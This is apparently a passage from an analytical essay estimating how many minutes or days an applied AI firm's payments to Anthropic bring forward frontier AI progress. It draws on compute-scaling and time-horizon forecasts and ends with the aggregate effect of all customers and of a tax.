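| Assumption changed | $10 million customer | 12% customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 7 days |
| A tenth of the payment is counterfactual | 3 minutes | 1.5 days |
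| All of the payment is counterfactual | 26 minutes | 15 days |
| There are five equal developers | 8 minutes | 4 days |
| Anthropic alone sets the pace | 39 minutes | 22 days |
| Inputs rise by 0.6% for each 1% of revenue | 8 minutes | 4 days |
| Inputs rise by 2.4% for each 1% of revenue | 31 minutes | 18 days |
| Anthropic cannot get any more chips or researchers | 0 | 0 |

For most firms the counterfactual share matters most, since it can be anything from nearly 100% to less than zero.

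The assumption of three equal developers is crude. Epoch AI estimates that five companies had the most computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, Anthropic was well behind, and SpaceX's AI unit was probably fifth. But a company with fewer chips can still build the best model, as Anthropic has since done. If progress at the frontier depends mostly on whichever company is ahead, a dollar paid to the leader has about three times the effect it had in the original example. A dollar paid to a follower would then do very little until the follower catches up.

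The 0.6 in the table is the elasticity that Anthropic's accounts suggest. The 2.4 is the donor's highest estimate. It assumes that each dollar of revenue attracts another $1.40 from investors and that Anthropic spends both amounts in its usual proportions. One extra customer is unlikely to have so large an effect, because Anthropic has had little trouble borrowing. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The companies behind Anthropic's $35 billion chip deal called it the first transaction of a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier developers.

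Revenue should matter more when the next increase in computing is much more expensive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much revenue the resulting products bring in, and then decide whether to continue, according to the article. Applied firms' payments would be part of that revenue.

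The effect may also arrive years after the payment. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, while an ordinary large data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. It expected each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power to add about a year to these delays, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI has not slowed yet, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

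### Whether the minutes accumulate

If the firm kept the same share of Anthropic's revenue for ten years, the calculated total would be more than two hours. This is probably an overestimate because of how the fifth assumption treats research.

Economists usually assume that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. A developer that always has 1% more chips and researchers than it otherwise would have pulls ahead at first, but its lead stops growing because it reaches the harder problems sooner. The lead levels off at the time the field would have taken to expand its inputs by 1%. If inputs triple every year, they grow by 0.00245% in about 12 minutes, so on this view the firm brings progress forward by about 12 minutes in total, however many years it keeps paying.

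In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 1% more research effort also eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1% in total, not by an extra 1% every year. Forecasters commonly make this assumption. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, one by Davidson and one by Epoch AI, that use it to convert research inputs into better software.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on it. They used METR's measure of task length, the time horizon. An AI agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that developers improve efficiency only as fast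 as their chips for experiments allow. Since the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates, it follows that

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the time horizon. If the number of researchers kept growing at its old rate, they estimate, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead.

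The argument holds only if extra compute affects the time horizon in the same way at every scale. The team tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods. Ten times as much compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The gains were slightly smaller for the largest models. The team acknowledges that two families are not much evidence.

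If compute follows OpenAI's own spending plans, in which its growth slows from about 2028, the forecast is that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. Reaching that horizon with an 80% success rate would take seven years longer than on the old trend. The delays would be longer still if the gains from compute tail off. The forecast is a year old, and the time-horizon measure is contested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's chart after reanalysing its data with new models. The gap between the two paths is therefore more informative than the dates.

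The applied firm's effect in minutes is larger when the field is growing slowly. If research inputs grew half as fast, the firm's 12 minutes would become about 23, because everyone else would take about twice as long to make up the same difference. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, so the same payment could be worth quite different amounts of time.

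If customers' payments together raise the growth rate of spending and not just its level, their effect keeps growing, and the gap between the forecast's two paths reaches four years. Three developers the size of Anthropic would earn $204 billion a year, and the $10 million firm would supply about one part in 20,000 of it. Even on the very generous assumption that customers' payments cause the whole gap, the firm's proportional share would be an hour and 43 minutes, or about 50 minutes if half of its payment is money the developers would not otherwise have received.

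### One firm and all of them

Anthropic's customers show how tiny effects add up. The table applies the worked example's assumptions to Sacra's figures for the year to September 2026, covering both the large customers, who supplied 74% of revenue, and the small ones, who supplied the rest.

| Customers | Average effect of one | Sum of the effects |
|---|---|---|
| 11,900 paying $100,000 or more | 5.5 minutes | 45 days |
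| About 40 million others | A thirtieth of a second | 16 days |

Most of these customers are not applied firms, but the arithmetic is the same for any group. Each customer's share of the effect, about a thirtieth of a second, is too small to detect. Rounding it down to zero would still be a mistake, because the total for all 40 million customers would then be zero too, and Anthropic would surely do less research if it lost a quarter of its revenue. Crediting or blaming each customer for the full 16 days would also be a mistake, because that is the effect of all 40 million together.

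Real budgets change in large steps, so a rare customer triggers a change and the rest probably make no difference. As in the market of a hundred identical firms, each customer's expected effect is still the average effect.

The sum is a poor guide to what would happen if all the customers left together, because no competitors would remain to replace their payments. If the 11,900 large customers left, the 45 days would become about 90, and more once investors became alarmed. Anthropic could make up part of the loss by selling its spare capacity to others more cheaply or using it for experiments.

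A founder deciding whether to start a firm should therefore consider only that firm's effect, which is no larger when thousands of other founders make the same choice. A government considering a tax on all AI services needs to consider the combined effect of all the firms it would tax. If the tax permanently cut every frontier developer's revenue and research inputs by 10%, it would eventually delay progress by about five weeks. If it also slowed the annual growth in investors' spending, the delay would keep growing, as it does in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues.

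A few minutes may still be worth a lot. Someone who would pay $1 billion to delay or hasten powerful AI by a day should value 13 minutes at about $9 million, nearly as much as the firm in the example pays Anthropic in a year. If they would pay only $1 million for the day, the 13 minutes would be worth about $9,000 to them.
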